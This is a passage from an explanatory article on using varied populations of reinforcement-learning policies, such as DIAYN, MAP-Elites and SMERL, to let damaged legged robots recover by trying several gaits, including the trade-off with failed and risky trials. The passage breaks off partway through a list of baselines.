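# Diverse policy populations for few-shot adaptation to changed dynamics in reinforcement learning, and the risk of unpredictable behaviour

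## Why policies fail when dynamics change, and how a varied set can help

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that picks an action from the current state. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and adjusts the policy to increase the numerical reward it collects. Engineers use such policies to make legged robots walk and robot arms handle objects. A policy tends to fit the physics of its training environment closely, so it can stop working when a motor burns out, a load grows heavier or the floor turns slippery.

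One remedy is to keep a population of policies that do the same task in different ways, an approach known since experiments on a damaged six-legged robot in 2015. After the dynamics change, the operator tries each policy briefly and keeps the best. Some of these trials go badly, which on a real machine can mean a fall.

### A walking robot as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another (the dynamics), a reward function and a distribution of starting states. For a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg, the state includes the tilt of the body and the angles and speeds of the twelve joints. An action is a list of twelve target angles, which a simple low-level controller turns into torques. The dynamics P(s′|s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads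 to the next state s′, and for a robot they are its physics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The policy for a 68 kg quadruped acts 50 times a second, so a 20-second episode contains 1,000 decisions. The reward rises when the robot moves at the commanded speed and falls when it wastes energy, moves jerkily or hits the ground with its shanks. The return is the total reward over one episode, and training algorithms often give later rewards slightly less weight.

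The probability of a whole episode τ, from the starting state s₀ onwards, is a product:

p(τ) = μ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here μ is the distribution of starting states and π is the policy. Training changes only π. When a joint fails, P changes while π stays the same, so the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. Errors then compound. For example, when a leg gives way, the body tips into a position that rarely came up in training, and the network's output for that position is based on little experience.

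The effect of a joint fault depends on how the joint fails. Gravina and colleagues distinguish a locked joint, which no longer moves, from one that has lost power, which is weak or swings freely. They simulate the loss of power by multiplying the motor's torque by a factor between zero and one. Knee faults were the hardest in their tests, and the robot often switched to walking on three legs. When a hip motor lost power, the robot could still make some use of the affected leg. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes similar changes in movement. A robot that has lost one leg has to shift its centre of mass over the remaining legs, and one that has lost both hind legs has to drag its body. A policy that has only practised trotting with an undamaged robot has had no reason to learn these movements.

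A change in dynamics can greatly reduce a policy's performance. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) reduced the torque of individual leg motors in a simulated quadruped with an arm. When a motor lost all its torque, a controller not designed to handle faults stayed upright in 29.4% of trials on average, and it failed immediately if the motor drove a calf. Their own controller, which was trained with such faults and estimates which joint is faulty, stayed upright in 80.8%.

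Large pretrained policies for robot arms have the same weakness. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested five of them under eleven physical changes that a camera cannot see, including weakened joints and a hidden load, and average success was 27.8%. One of them, Cosmos Policy, fell from 95.0% with no change to 33.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that in such cases the plan is usually still right and only the commands are wrong, as when an arm at half strength moves only half as far as it should. Stronger commands can often fix this, and a single policy that adapts online may be enough. A quadruped with a dead knee motor is worse off, because its healthy gait no longer works.

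### Preparing for the change in advance

The obvious solution is to train the policy on such changes. Domain randomisation trains one policy in many simulated versions of the environment, drawing their physical properties at random from ranges an engineer has set. For example, Gravina and colleagues vary each link's mass by up to 20% either way and the torso's mass from 5 kg below to 10 kg above normal, and disable a random joint at a random moment. Robust training uses an adversary to disturb the robot while it learns, or optimises for the worst case in some other way. Meta-learning trains on a distribution of tasks or environments so that the policy adapts quickly to a new one from the same distribution.

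Most methods of these kinds need training environments that vary or are disturbed, and someone has to decide which variations matter. Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to asking a student to learn on several cars before getting a driving licence. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the limits of such preparation when they hold that it handles only variations seen in training. Zhong and colleagues trained their controller only on weakened motors, then tested it on a real robot with a locked joint. In 20 attempts to lift an object onto a 50 cm table, the robot stayed up 19 times and finished the task 16 times. At 90 cm, the counts fell to 14 and 9, so the training carried over to a related fault, but less well when the task was harder.

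The population approach assumes only one training environment and no list of likely faults. Retraining after the fault is also possible, but Gaya and colleagues point out that it can take a lot of further interaction with the changed system.

### Trying each policy on the changed system

Few-shot adaptation with a population runs as follows.

1. Train n policies for the same task in one environment.
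2. Wait for the change. The states and actions keep their meaning, but the dynamics differ.
3. Run every policy for a small number of episodes in the changed environment and record its average return.
4. Keep the policy with the highest return and use it from then on.

The operator chooses a policy by its return alone, so no one has to retrain anything or find out what broke. But the operator must be able to measure the return after the change, which is easy for distance walked and harder for a task that a person has to judge.

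The number of episodes used to choose a policy varies. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, ran each of five policies once. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, ran each of ten policies for 20 episodes, a total of 200 before the robot chooses one. One episode per policy is enough if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise a policy can win by luck, and its score will overstate how well it usually performs. Kumar and colleagues corrected for the inflated score by running the chosen policy five more times and reporting the average of those runs.

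All these episodes take place on the changed system, because a simulator of the healthy robot does not model the damage. Every candidate policy therefore has to be tried on the damaged robot, including those that will make it fall.

Falls during the trial phase don't affect the standard performance score, which Gaya and colleagues define as the average return over the episodes that follow. This is fair in a simulator, where the robot can simply be reset, but a real 68 kg robot that has fallen over may not be ready to try the next candidate.

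### What ten policies buy, and what they cost

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) counts a policy as successful after a change if its return is at least a set fraction, such as 0.9 or 0.7, of the best return in the original environment. Suppose each policy succeeds with probability 0.2 after a given change. If ten policies fail independently, all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.89. Ten copies of one policy all succeed or all fail, so the probability that at least one succeeds stays at 0.2.

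On average eight of the ten trials still fail. Variety does nothing to lower that number. Suppose further that one failed trial in twenty damages the robot, and that the trials do not affect each other. Then the benefit and the hazard grow together:

| Policies tried | Chance that at least one copes | Average number of failed trials | Chance of damage during the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
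| 5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 8 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 16 | 0.56 |

An operator who stops at the first policy that works well enough has fewer failed trials, about 3.6 on average for a population of ten, but may miss a better policy further down the list.

The figure of 0.89 assumes that failures are independent, but real failures tend to share causes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two software agents running on the same language model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Agents built on models from different vendors also tended to fail together, though less strongly.

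Suppose instead that half of all changes are so severe that no policy in the population can cope, and that each policy independently copes with any other change with probability 0.4. Each policy's overall chance of coping is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one of ten copes is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or just under 0.5, and enlarging the population cannot raise it above 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues used their method, SMERL, to train five deliberately varied policies on a simulated two-legged runner, then applied a force to one of its joints. Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. At a force of 300, the best policy scored −223 and the worst −1,239, so the choice of policy made a large difference. The policy that had been best in training came fourth. At a force of 900, all five did badly, scoring between −1,238 and −1,425, so choosing among them could no longer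 help much.

Some of the gain comes merely from having several policies. Kumar and colleagues also compared one ordinary policy with five ordinary policies that had no reward for being different, and the five did better in every test but one. Xu and colleagues found the same with robots that had broken joints, where a single policy did much worse than ten trained separately. On a measure of how varied their behaviour was, those ten also scored close to two methods that reward diversity, perhaps because each had started from different random weights. Any diversity method should therefore be compared with an equal number of ordinary policies.

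### What counts as different

One can compare two policies by how much their actions differ in the same state. One can also compare the states they visit, so that a trot and a three-legged hop count as different because the body passes through different positions. A third option is to compare their parameters, the numbers inside the networks, in the hope that networks with different parameters will react differently when conditions change.

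*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), distinguishes policies by the states they reach rather than the actions they take, because differences in action that don't affect the environment are of little use. For example, someone watching a robot arm grip a cup cannot tell how hard it grips if the cup does not move. DIAYN trains one network with an extra input, the latent variable z, which determines which policy the network follows. Training aims to make states reveal as much as possible about z.

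Mutual information measures this. Start with entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), the uncertainty about which policy is acting before one has seen anything. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty left, on average, after one has seen a state. The mutual information is the difference:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s)] − E[log p(z)]

The averages are over the policies and the states they visit. If all policies visit the same states equally often, knowing the state doesn't help identify the policy, so I is zero. I reaches its maximum, H(Z), when no two policies ever visit the same state.

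The trouble is p(z|s), the true probability that policy z is acting given state s. Computing it would take a sum over everything that every policy might do. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to guess z from the state. Replacing p by q can only lower the result, because the gap

E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)]

is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. It follows that

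I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

and the expression inside the brackets becomes the reward for each step:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With ten equally likely policies, −log p(z) is log 10, about 2.30 in natural logarithms. If the discriminator assigns every policy the same probability, q is 0.1 and the reward is zero. If it assigns all the probability to the correct policy, q is 1 and the reward is 2.30. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) gives the general values for N policies, which are zero for a uniform prediction and log N for a perfect one. The reward can also be negative. If the discriminator assigns nearly all the probability to another policy and only 0.01 to the correct one, the reward is −2.30.

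Training alternates between the two networks. At the start of each episode, the program draws a z and keeps it fixed until the end. The policy learns from the reward above to reach states that reveal z, and the discriminator learns from those states to guess z more accurately. Training is cooperative because a correct guess improves both networks' objectives. *VendiRL* (2025), a later work on this family of methods, explains that this should produce variety because the discriminator can only succeed if different policies reach distinct regions of whatever it observes.

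Two further choices help keep the policies distinct. Eysenbach and colleagues keep p(z) uniform, because an earlier method that learned p(z) soon sampled only a handful of policies and stopped training the rest. They also reward randomness in the actions, because a policy that acts partly at random must visit states far from those the others visit to remain recognisable.

None of this guarantees that the policies will differ in useful ways. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in states can be enough to tell two policies apart. Ten gaits that differ only by a small lean of the body might earn nearly the full reward and then all fail when the same knee breaks. The formula also contains no task reward, so DIAYN taught a simulated runner to go forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also to do flips and to fall over. A simulated four-legged robot learned to jump and to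 walk along many curves, but never in a straight line.

For adaptation, every policy in the set should at least perform the task on the undamaged robot, which is why SMERL later gave the discriminator reward only to policies whose return was already close to the best. The 2015 work on a six-legged robot used no discriminator and instead specified in advance that policies should vary in how much of the time each foot spends on the ground.

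## The damaged hexapod: choosing a gait from thousands

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot (a hexapod) a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits, damaged the robot and had it search the repertoire for a gait that still worked. After a typical injury, the search took eight trials and about a minute. *Nature* published the work in 2015, and later repertoire methods build on it.

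The robot has three motors in each leg and a depth camera for estimating its speed. Its task is to walk forwards as fast as possible, so a gait's return is the distance the robot covers in five seconds. A gait consists of 36 numbers, six per leg, which set how far the joints swing, when they swing in each one-second cycle, and how long they stay raised. These policies are much simpler than neural networks because each one repeats a fixed rhythm without using the robot's state. But each number can take 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits, and most of them hardly move the robot.

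### Filling the repertoire

Cully and colleagues built the repertoire in a simulator, with a model of the undamaged robot. They used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for many different solutions that each perform well compared with similar ones.

1. Choose a behaviour descriptor, a short vector that summarises what a policy does. For the hexapod it has six numbers, the share of time each foot spends on the ground.
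2. Divide the space of descriptors into cells. With five levels per foot (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.
3. Simulate 400 random gaits and store each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
4. Pick a stored gait at random, copy it and vary the copy. Each of the 36 numbers has a 5% chance of being redrawn, so about two change.
5. Simulate the copy for five seconds and find its cell. If the cell is empty or holds a slower gait, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
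6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, in this case until the total reaches 40 million simulated gaits.

A gait competes only with others in its own cell. A limp that never uses the left middle leg may be much slower than the best gait overall, but it stays in the repertoire as long as it is the fastest way to walk without that leg. An ordinary optimiser would discard it, even though the robot needs it if the leg breaks off.

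Varying stored gaits works better than drawing new ones at random because good gaits of different kinds often have a lot in common. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had filled 12,968 cells, or 83%, with gaits that averaged 0.22 metres per second. Random sampling with the same number of simulations filled 8,624 cells with gaits that averaged 0.06 metres per second.

Building one repertoire took two weeks on a 16-core computer. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) calculate that 40 million trials of five seconds each would take a real robot 6.3 years. MAP-Elites can run without a simulator if far fewer trials are enough. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), a companion to the *Nature* hexapod paper, describes the algorithm and includes a test run directly on a soft robot arm that was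 too complex to simulate.

Neural networks have far more than 36 parameters, and random changes to them seldom help. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) evolved networks for a simulated four-legged walker. A standard version of the algorithm, which varied networks at random, failed to produce gaits that coped with damaged joints, and so did a version that only explored. Versions that spent at least half of the time seeking a high return produced useful repertoires, so variety alone was not enough.

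### Searching the repertoire on the damaged robot

An operator can try five or ten policies in turn, but trying 13,000 at about eight seconds each would keep the damaged robot walking for 29 hours. Cully and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or effort. It builds a statistical model from the measurements so far, uses the model to choose the next measurement, and then updates the model.

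The model here is a Gaussian process, which gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty, and assumes that similar gaits perform similarly. The prediction for gait x starts at its simulated speed, P(x). After some trials it becomes

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − P(χ))

where χ stands for the gaits tried so far and y for their measured speeds, so the bracket holds the simulator's errors. The vector k lists how similar x is to each tried gait. The matrix K lists how similar the tried gaits are to one another, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. In other words, the model corrects each simulated speed by the errors seen in similar gaits.

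The similarity between two gaits runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the distance between their descriptors. With the hexapod's settings, it is about 0.75 if the share of time one foot spends on the ground differs by 25 percentage points, and about 0.06 if that foot is always down in one gait and never down in the other.

The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where μ is the predicted speed and σ is the uncertainty, which is 1 for a gait unlike any tried so far and close to 0 for one already tried. The second term favours unexplored kinds of gait only slightly, because most of the exploring has already been done in simulation. The search stops when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest remaining prediction, or after 20 trials.

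Suppose the repertoire held only four gaits. A and B have a similarity of 0.75, C and D have a similarity of 0.5, and the two pairs have nothing in common. Speeds are in metres per second:

| Gait | Simulated speed | After trying A | After trying C | After trying D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.08 (measured) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.22 (measured) | 0.22 |
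| D | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 (measured) |

The robot tries A first because its simulated speed is highest. A is 0.32 slower than predicted, perhaps because it relies on the broken leg. The prediction for B therefore drops by 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.24, and B goes from second place to third without a trial. The robot tries C next because it now has the highest prediction. C is 0.12 slower than predicted, which lowers the prediction for D by half as much, to 0.26. The best measured speed, 0.22, is less than 90% of D's prediction, so the robot tries D and measures 0.25. No remaining prediction is higher, so the search stops.

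Ruling out one of four gaits saves little, but in the full repertoire a single trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10% of the gaits, or some 1,300. Cully and colleagues chose this reach as a compromise. With a much shorter reach, the search rarely finished within 20 trials. A much longer one ended the search sooner but risked rejecting good gaits along with bad ones, and the median speed in simulation fell from 0.25 to 0.22.

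### What the robot recovered

Cully and colleagues built eight repertoires and ran the search five times with each, in six conditions, for a total of 240 runs on the physical robot. They compared the result with a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two alternating groups of three. The table gives median speeds in metres per second:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
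|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The slowest 5% of runs took at least 16 trials and 134 seconds, a little over the "less than two minutes" in the abstract. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials.

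When the robot lost its left middle leg, fast gaits remained mainly in the cells where that leg had hardly touched the ground. A simulation of the healthy robot can help a damaged one because a gait that does not use the broken part works much the same before and after the damage, so its simulated speed is still roughly right.

The hand-designed gait is an easy baseline, since nobody designed it for a robot with five legs. Cully and colleagues ran a harder comparison in simulation, removing each leg in turn. It included policy gradient, which improves a gait by small steps in whichever direction increases speed. Median speeds after 17 and 150 trials were:

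| What the robot searched | How it searched | 17 trials | 150 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | Bayesian optimisation, starting from simulated speeds | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Repertoire | Random choice | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Repertoire | Bayesian optimisation, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Repertoire | Policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| All 36 numbers | Bayesian optimisation | 0.04 | 0.08 |
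| All 36 numbers | Policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit came from the repertoire of gaits. A robot that tried 17 of them at random and kept the best reached a speed of 0.21, about four fifths of the full method's speed. Bayesian optimisation was no better than random choice unless it started from the simulated speeds.

The experiment didn't compare the repertoire with a large set of fast gaits chosen without regard to how they differ. Such a set would be the counterpart of the five ordinary policies against which Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL. The results therefore show that a repertoire of gaits that are both fast and varied is very useful after damage, but not how much of this is due to the variety.

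### Does it matter how the gaits differ?

Cully and colleagues repeated the simulated test with eleven different descriptors, including the tilt of the body, the energy each leg uses and the force each foot puts on the ground. After 17 trials, the median speeds were all between 0.20 and 0.24. They then built repertoires using six quantities drawn at random from the 63 that make up these descriptors, and these reached 0.23, compared with 0.24 for foot contact. On the physical robot, a descriptor based on body tilt gave similar results in the two conditions they tested. They conclude that the choice of descriptor is not critical.

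That holds for the typical run, but results differed more across descriptors in the bad runs. The 5th percentile of speed was 0.19 with foot contact, 0.14 with the random descriptors, and 0.08 with the worst of the eleven, which was each foot's share of the total ground force. An operator with one damaged robot and no second chance may care more about these figures than about the median.

The random draws were also likely to suit the test, in which every simulated injury was the loss of a leg. Of the 63 quantities, 48 describe a single leg, so almost any draw would produce gaits that use the legs in different ways.

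In a second experiment, an eight-jointed robot arm had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the final position of the gripper, and each cell kept the arm posture with the most even joint angles. The arm reached the bin in every run under 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs under the other two. In those cases, the repertoire lacked the postures that would have worked. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which records where the gripper ends up but not how the arm gets it there. If a stuck joint rules out the one posture stored for a position, the repertoire contains no other posture for that position.

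### Recovering without resets

Some gaits made the damaged hexapod flip over. The camera then gave absurd distances, so Cully and colleagues counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero. A fall therefore scored no worse than standing still, and the search did not otherwise penalise falls. SafeAPT, a later method, adds a safety limit to this kind of search.

The search also requires someone to put the robot back at the start after each trial, which is impossible in a collapsed building. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) let the robot learn while it carries on with its task. Their repertoire holds about 1,500 three-second moves, indexed by where the robot ends up. A planner searches possible sequences of moves, accounting for obstacles, and the robot makes the first move of the best sequence. Gaussian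 processes then use the result to correct the predicted outcomes of similar moves, and the robot plans again from its new position.

They removed the right middle leg of a physical hexapod and sent it to a series of targets about 2.8 metres apart. In one arena it needed a median of 13 moves per target with learned corrections, against 28 when it planned with the uncorrected repertoire. In a second arena the medians were 18 and 25. Learning helped more than it had in simulation, because the corrections also compensated for the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical system it models. The robot needed a map of the obstacles and an external camera system to track its position.

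This repertoire has only one way to reach each place. If that way depends on the missing leg, the robot has to go somewhere else. Adding foot contact to the descriptor would provide alternatives, but the number of cells grows quickly with each added dimension. Allard and colleagues split the problem into three layers. The bottom layer stores one-second movements of a single leg, the middle layer combines six of these into a one-second step, and the top layer chains three steps together. The middle layer also records which feet each step uses, so the robot can follow the same route using different legs.

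A physical hexapod without its right middle leg solved a maze in a median of 26 actions with the layered repertoire. With single-layer repertoires, it took 46 actions when the descriptor included foot contact and 53 when it didn't. Luck in training also mattered, since one of the four repertoires without foot contact needed only 28 actions and the others needed more than 50. Choosing the feet at random took 32 actions, which was not a statistically significant difference from 26, so much of the benefit again came from the repertoire itself.

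Short trials can also be misleading. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) describes a method, tested on a simulated hexapod, that predicts how well each of 24 gaits will hold up over repeated use, then checks the most promising ones in trials of less than a second without resetting the robot. Its final gaits scored 0.106 higher on average, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, than those chosen by a search modelled on that of Cully and colleagues, and the share of very poor final gaits was 28 percentage points lower. Scores were still low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg.

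Kim also scored how well the robot moved during the search. Adapting was not clearly better than keeping the old gait on a measure that combined performance during the search with the final gait. With locked joints, where the old gait still worked fairly well, the final gait improved but the combined score fell slightly on average, perhaps because the robot spent time on worse gaits before finding a better one.

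### Learning the repertoire on the robot itself

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard et al., 2025) introduces URSA, a method that needs neither an engineer's simulator nor a hand-written descriptor. It trains one network to produce many gaits on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The robot collects data during five hours of walking, and a second network uses the data to learn to predict the robot's movements. The first network does most of its practice on these predictions. A third network compresses the joint angles and body height into two numbers, which serve as the descriptor. A constraint keeps the body upright so that the robot does not learn different ways of falling.

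After damage, the robot searches 512 gaits with Cully and colleagues' method, using up to eight trials. URSA did better than the baselines in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot, though with only two runs of each. People still have to bring the robot back when it leaves its training area and decide what the descriptor network observes. Grillotti and colleagues warn that if they left out the rear joints, the gaits would probably vary less in how they use the rear legs, and the robot would cope less well when a rear leg failed. AutoQD and DOMiNO also find their measures of difference automatically, from the states a policy visits.

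In simulation, URSA did better than the baselines when a joint in the upper leg failed, but when whole legs failed, a rival method, DOMiNiC, did better with only eight policies, each of which had to achieve at least 90% of the best return on the undamaged robot. URSA's gaits all come from one network, and Grillotti and colleagues note that some rely on the same legs, so the same injury can disable many of them at once.

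## SMERL: several near-optimal ways to do one task

The hexapod had a repertoire of thousands of gaits, and an engineer had to specify how they should differ. SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains only a handful of neural-network policies and uses a discriminator to make them differ. Under its near-optimality constraint, every policy should also earn a return close to the best known in the training environment. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to a person who remembers several paths through a forest and can take a slightly longer one when the shortest is blocked.

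### What an ideal set would do

Ideally, the set would contain a good policy for every change the robot might face. Kumar and colleagues write this as

Π* = arg max_Π̄ [ min_M′ ( max_π R_M′(π) ) ]

where Π̄ is a candidate set of policies, π is a policy in that set, M′ is one of the changed environments, and R_M′(π) is the return that π earns there. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. In each changed environment, the operator uses the best policy in the set. The set's score is the return in the environment where even its best policy does worst, and the aim is to find the set with the highest score.

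The first version of the paper summed the returns over environments instead of taking the minimum. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where Kumar and colleagues published the work, objected that a sum can hide a failure. Suppose one set of policies earns 10, 10 and 0 in three changed environments, and another earns 6 in each. The first set has the higher sum despite failing in one environment, but the second has the higher minimum. The reviewer also pointed out that without a limit on the size of the set, the best choice is to include every possible policy. In practice, the number of latent values sets the limit.

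Training cannot use this objective directly because it has no access to the changed environments. SMERL therefore solves a different problem in the training environment M:

maximise I(τ; z) subject to R_M(π_z) ≥ R_M(π*) − ε for every z

Here τ is a whole episode, z is the latent variable that selects a policy, π* is the best policy for M, and ε is the loss of return the designer will accept. The policies should be as easy as possible to distinguish by their episodes, as long as each does the task nearly as well as π*.

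Mutual information over whole episodes, I(τ; z), is hard to estimate, so Kumar and colleagues replace it with the sum of I(s; z) over the states in an episode, which DIAYN's discriminator can approximate. This sum can exceed I(τ; z), so it is not a lower bound in general, though they describe it as one. With five policies, I(τ; z) is at most log 5, or 1.61, while the sum over a 500-step episode can reach 805. The average over the steps is a valid lower bound. For episodes of fixed length, the sum and the average are largest for the same policies, so the error affects only the size of the bonus.

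### A bonus for policies that pass the threshold

The reward that SMERL uses at each step is

r_SMERL = r + α · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · r̃

where r is the task reward and r̃ = log q(z|s) − log p(z) is the discriminator reward from DIAYN. The term in square brackets compares the return of the whole episode, R, with the threshold. It equals 1 if the episode reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The number α sets the size of the bonus.

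Training runs as follows.

1. Train one ordinary policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and also rewards some randomness in the actions. Use its return as R*.
2. Pick one of the latent values at random and run that policy for an episode.
3. Add up the task rewards and compare the total with R* − ε.
4. If the episode reached the threshold, add the bonus to the reward for each step. Otherwise, leave the task reward as it is.
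5. Update the policies with SAC, and train the discriminator to guess z from the states.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.

In the main experiments, α was 10 and ε was 10% of the ordinary policy's return. Suppose an ordinary walking policy earns 900 over 200 steps, so the threshold for receiving the bonus is 810. The bonus can reach 10 × log 5, about 16 per step, while the task reward is about 4.5 per step. A policy above the threshold therefore gains far more from being recognisable than from walking a little faster, and the risk of losing the bonus is the main thing that keeps it from slowing down further.

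Because the bonus depends on the whole episode, the same action in the same state can earn it in one episode and not in another. A second NeurIPS reviewer could not tell from the submitted paper how the comparison with R* worked, and the published version includes pseudocode. A third objected that SMERL needs to know the best return in advance, so the user must first solve the task with another method. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, report that a good estimate of the best return is key to stable training under this kind of constraint.

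If no policy exceeds the threshold, SMERL never applies the bonus that pushes the policies apart. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) says this may happen with a simulated humanoid, because a high enough return is hard to reach. In stag-hunt games, where cooperating gives the highest return but is risky, SMERL's returns stayed low and all its policies appeared to follow the same uncooperative strategy. With five latent values, SMERL also learned only one strategy on each map of a StarCraft benchmark.

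The designer also has to choose ε and α. One reviewer asked how anyone could do this without changed environments to test the choice on. Kumar and colleagues trained SMERL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with four values of α and three of ε, and kept the values that worked best in a changed environment, where an obstacle stood in the runner's way. Only the training relied on a single environment. The chosen α was the largest they tried and the chosen ε was the smallest, so better values may lie outside the range they tested. They also found that robustness was sensitive to ε.

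### Which changes the theory covers

Kumar and colleagues define the set of changed environments for which they expect SMERL to work. Let π′ be the best policy for a changed environment M′. Then M′ belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

1. In the original environment, π′ earns a return within ε of the best.
2. π′ produces the same distribution of trajectories in both environments.

A blocked path can meet both conditions. Suppose a robot loses one point per step and its shortest route takes 10 steps. If a wall closes that route, the best remaining one takes 12. This longer route was also available before the change and scored only two points less than the shortest. The robot passes through the same places along it with or without the wall. With ε = 3, the theory covers this change.

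A heavier leg generally fails the second condition. If the leg's resistance to turning doubles, the same torque swings it half as far in the same time (ignoring gravity). A policy that pushes harder to compensate would overshoot on the original robot. Any policy that moves the leg therefore produces different trajectories in the two environments.

If a motor dies and actions are torques, a policy that never uses that motor moves the robot in the same way before and after the failure, which satisfies the second condition. The obstacle is the first condition. When one of the hexapod's legs lost power, the gaits it found were typically 31% slower than those it found when undamaged. A gait that slow would fall well short of a threshold set at 90% of the best return, so SMERL would not give it a bonus for being different, whereas MAP-Elites would keep it.

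Four propositions connect this set of environments to SMERL's objective, assuming finite state and action sets. By Proposition 1, the best policy for any environment in the set is near-optimal in the original environment. This follows directly from the first condition.

Proposition 2 is the converse, that every near-optimal policy is the best policy for some environment in the set. The proof constructs new dynamics that make a given policy optimal, but does not show that the second condition holds. For any near-optimal deterministic policy, we can easily close this gap by leaving the results of its own actions unchanged and attaching a large penalty to every other action. This makes the policy optimal without changing its trajectories.

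This also makes the proposition much less useful than it sounds. No likely fault punishes every action except one in each state, yet the theory counts such an environment just as much as a blocked path. An operator who knows that a policy is optimal in some environment still doesn't know how likely that environment is. The bonus also doesn't favour useful differences. In robot manipulation, Braun and colleagues observe that DIAYN's discriminator can exploit differences in the arm's joint angles that have no effect on the object.

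With Proposition 3, one can look for policies that can reproduce certain trajectories in the original environment, instead of policies that earn high returns in changed ones. By the second condition, the best policy for a changed environment follows the same trajectories there as in the original. So a set of policies that can reproduce the trajectories of every near-optimal policy contains a best policy for every environment the theory covers.

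Proposition 4 states that maximising mutual information under the near-optimality constraint produces such a set, provided there are at least as many latent values as near-optimal policies. A route with two equally good options at each of 20 junctions already allows 2²⁰, or about a million, near-optimal policies, whereas the experiments on simulated robots used five latent values. Kumar and colleagues note that with too few latent values, some near-optimal policies have to be left out, and because some omissions matter more than others, the theory would need a way to measure how far apart two trajectories are. The guarantee therefore does not apply to SMERL in practice, and the case for a small population has to rest on experiments.

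### Tests on three simulated robots

As a first illustration, Kumar and colleagues trained six policies to steer a point across a square arena. SMERL's policies took clearly different routes to the goal, while nearly all of ordinary SAC's routes were straight.

The main tests used HalfCheetah, which had to reach a goal a short distance ahead, and two robots that had to move forwards at a target speed, the two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper. Each faced three kinds of perturbation at increasing strengths:

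- an obstacle of increasing height;
- a force on one joint between steps 10 and 15 of the episode;
- a motor failure that began at step 10 and lasted up to 100 steps, affecting four motors in HalfCheetah and two in each of the other robots.

An episode lasted up to 500 steps for HalfCheetah and 200 for the others, so the pushes were very short and the motors always recovered, whereas the hexapod's leg stayed broken. The SMERL experiments mostly tested whether a robot could get through a brief disturbance, which may require different abilities from walking with permanent damage.

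SMERL had five policies and five trial episodes, one for each policy. Kumar and colleagues compared it with five alternatives:

- SAC with one policy;
- SAC with five policies and no reward for being different;
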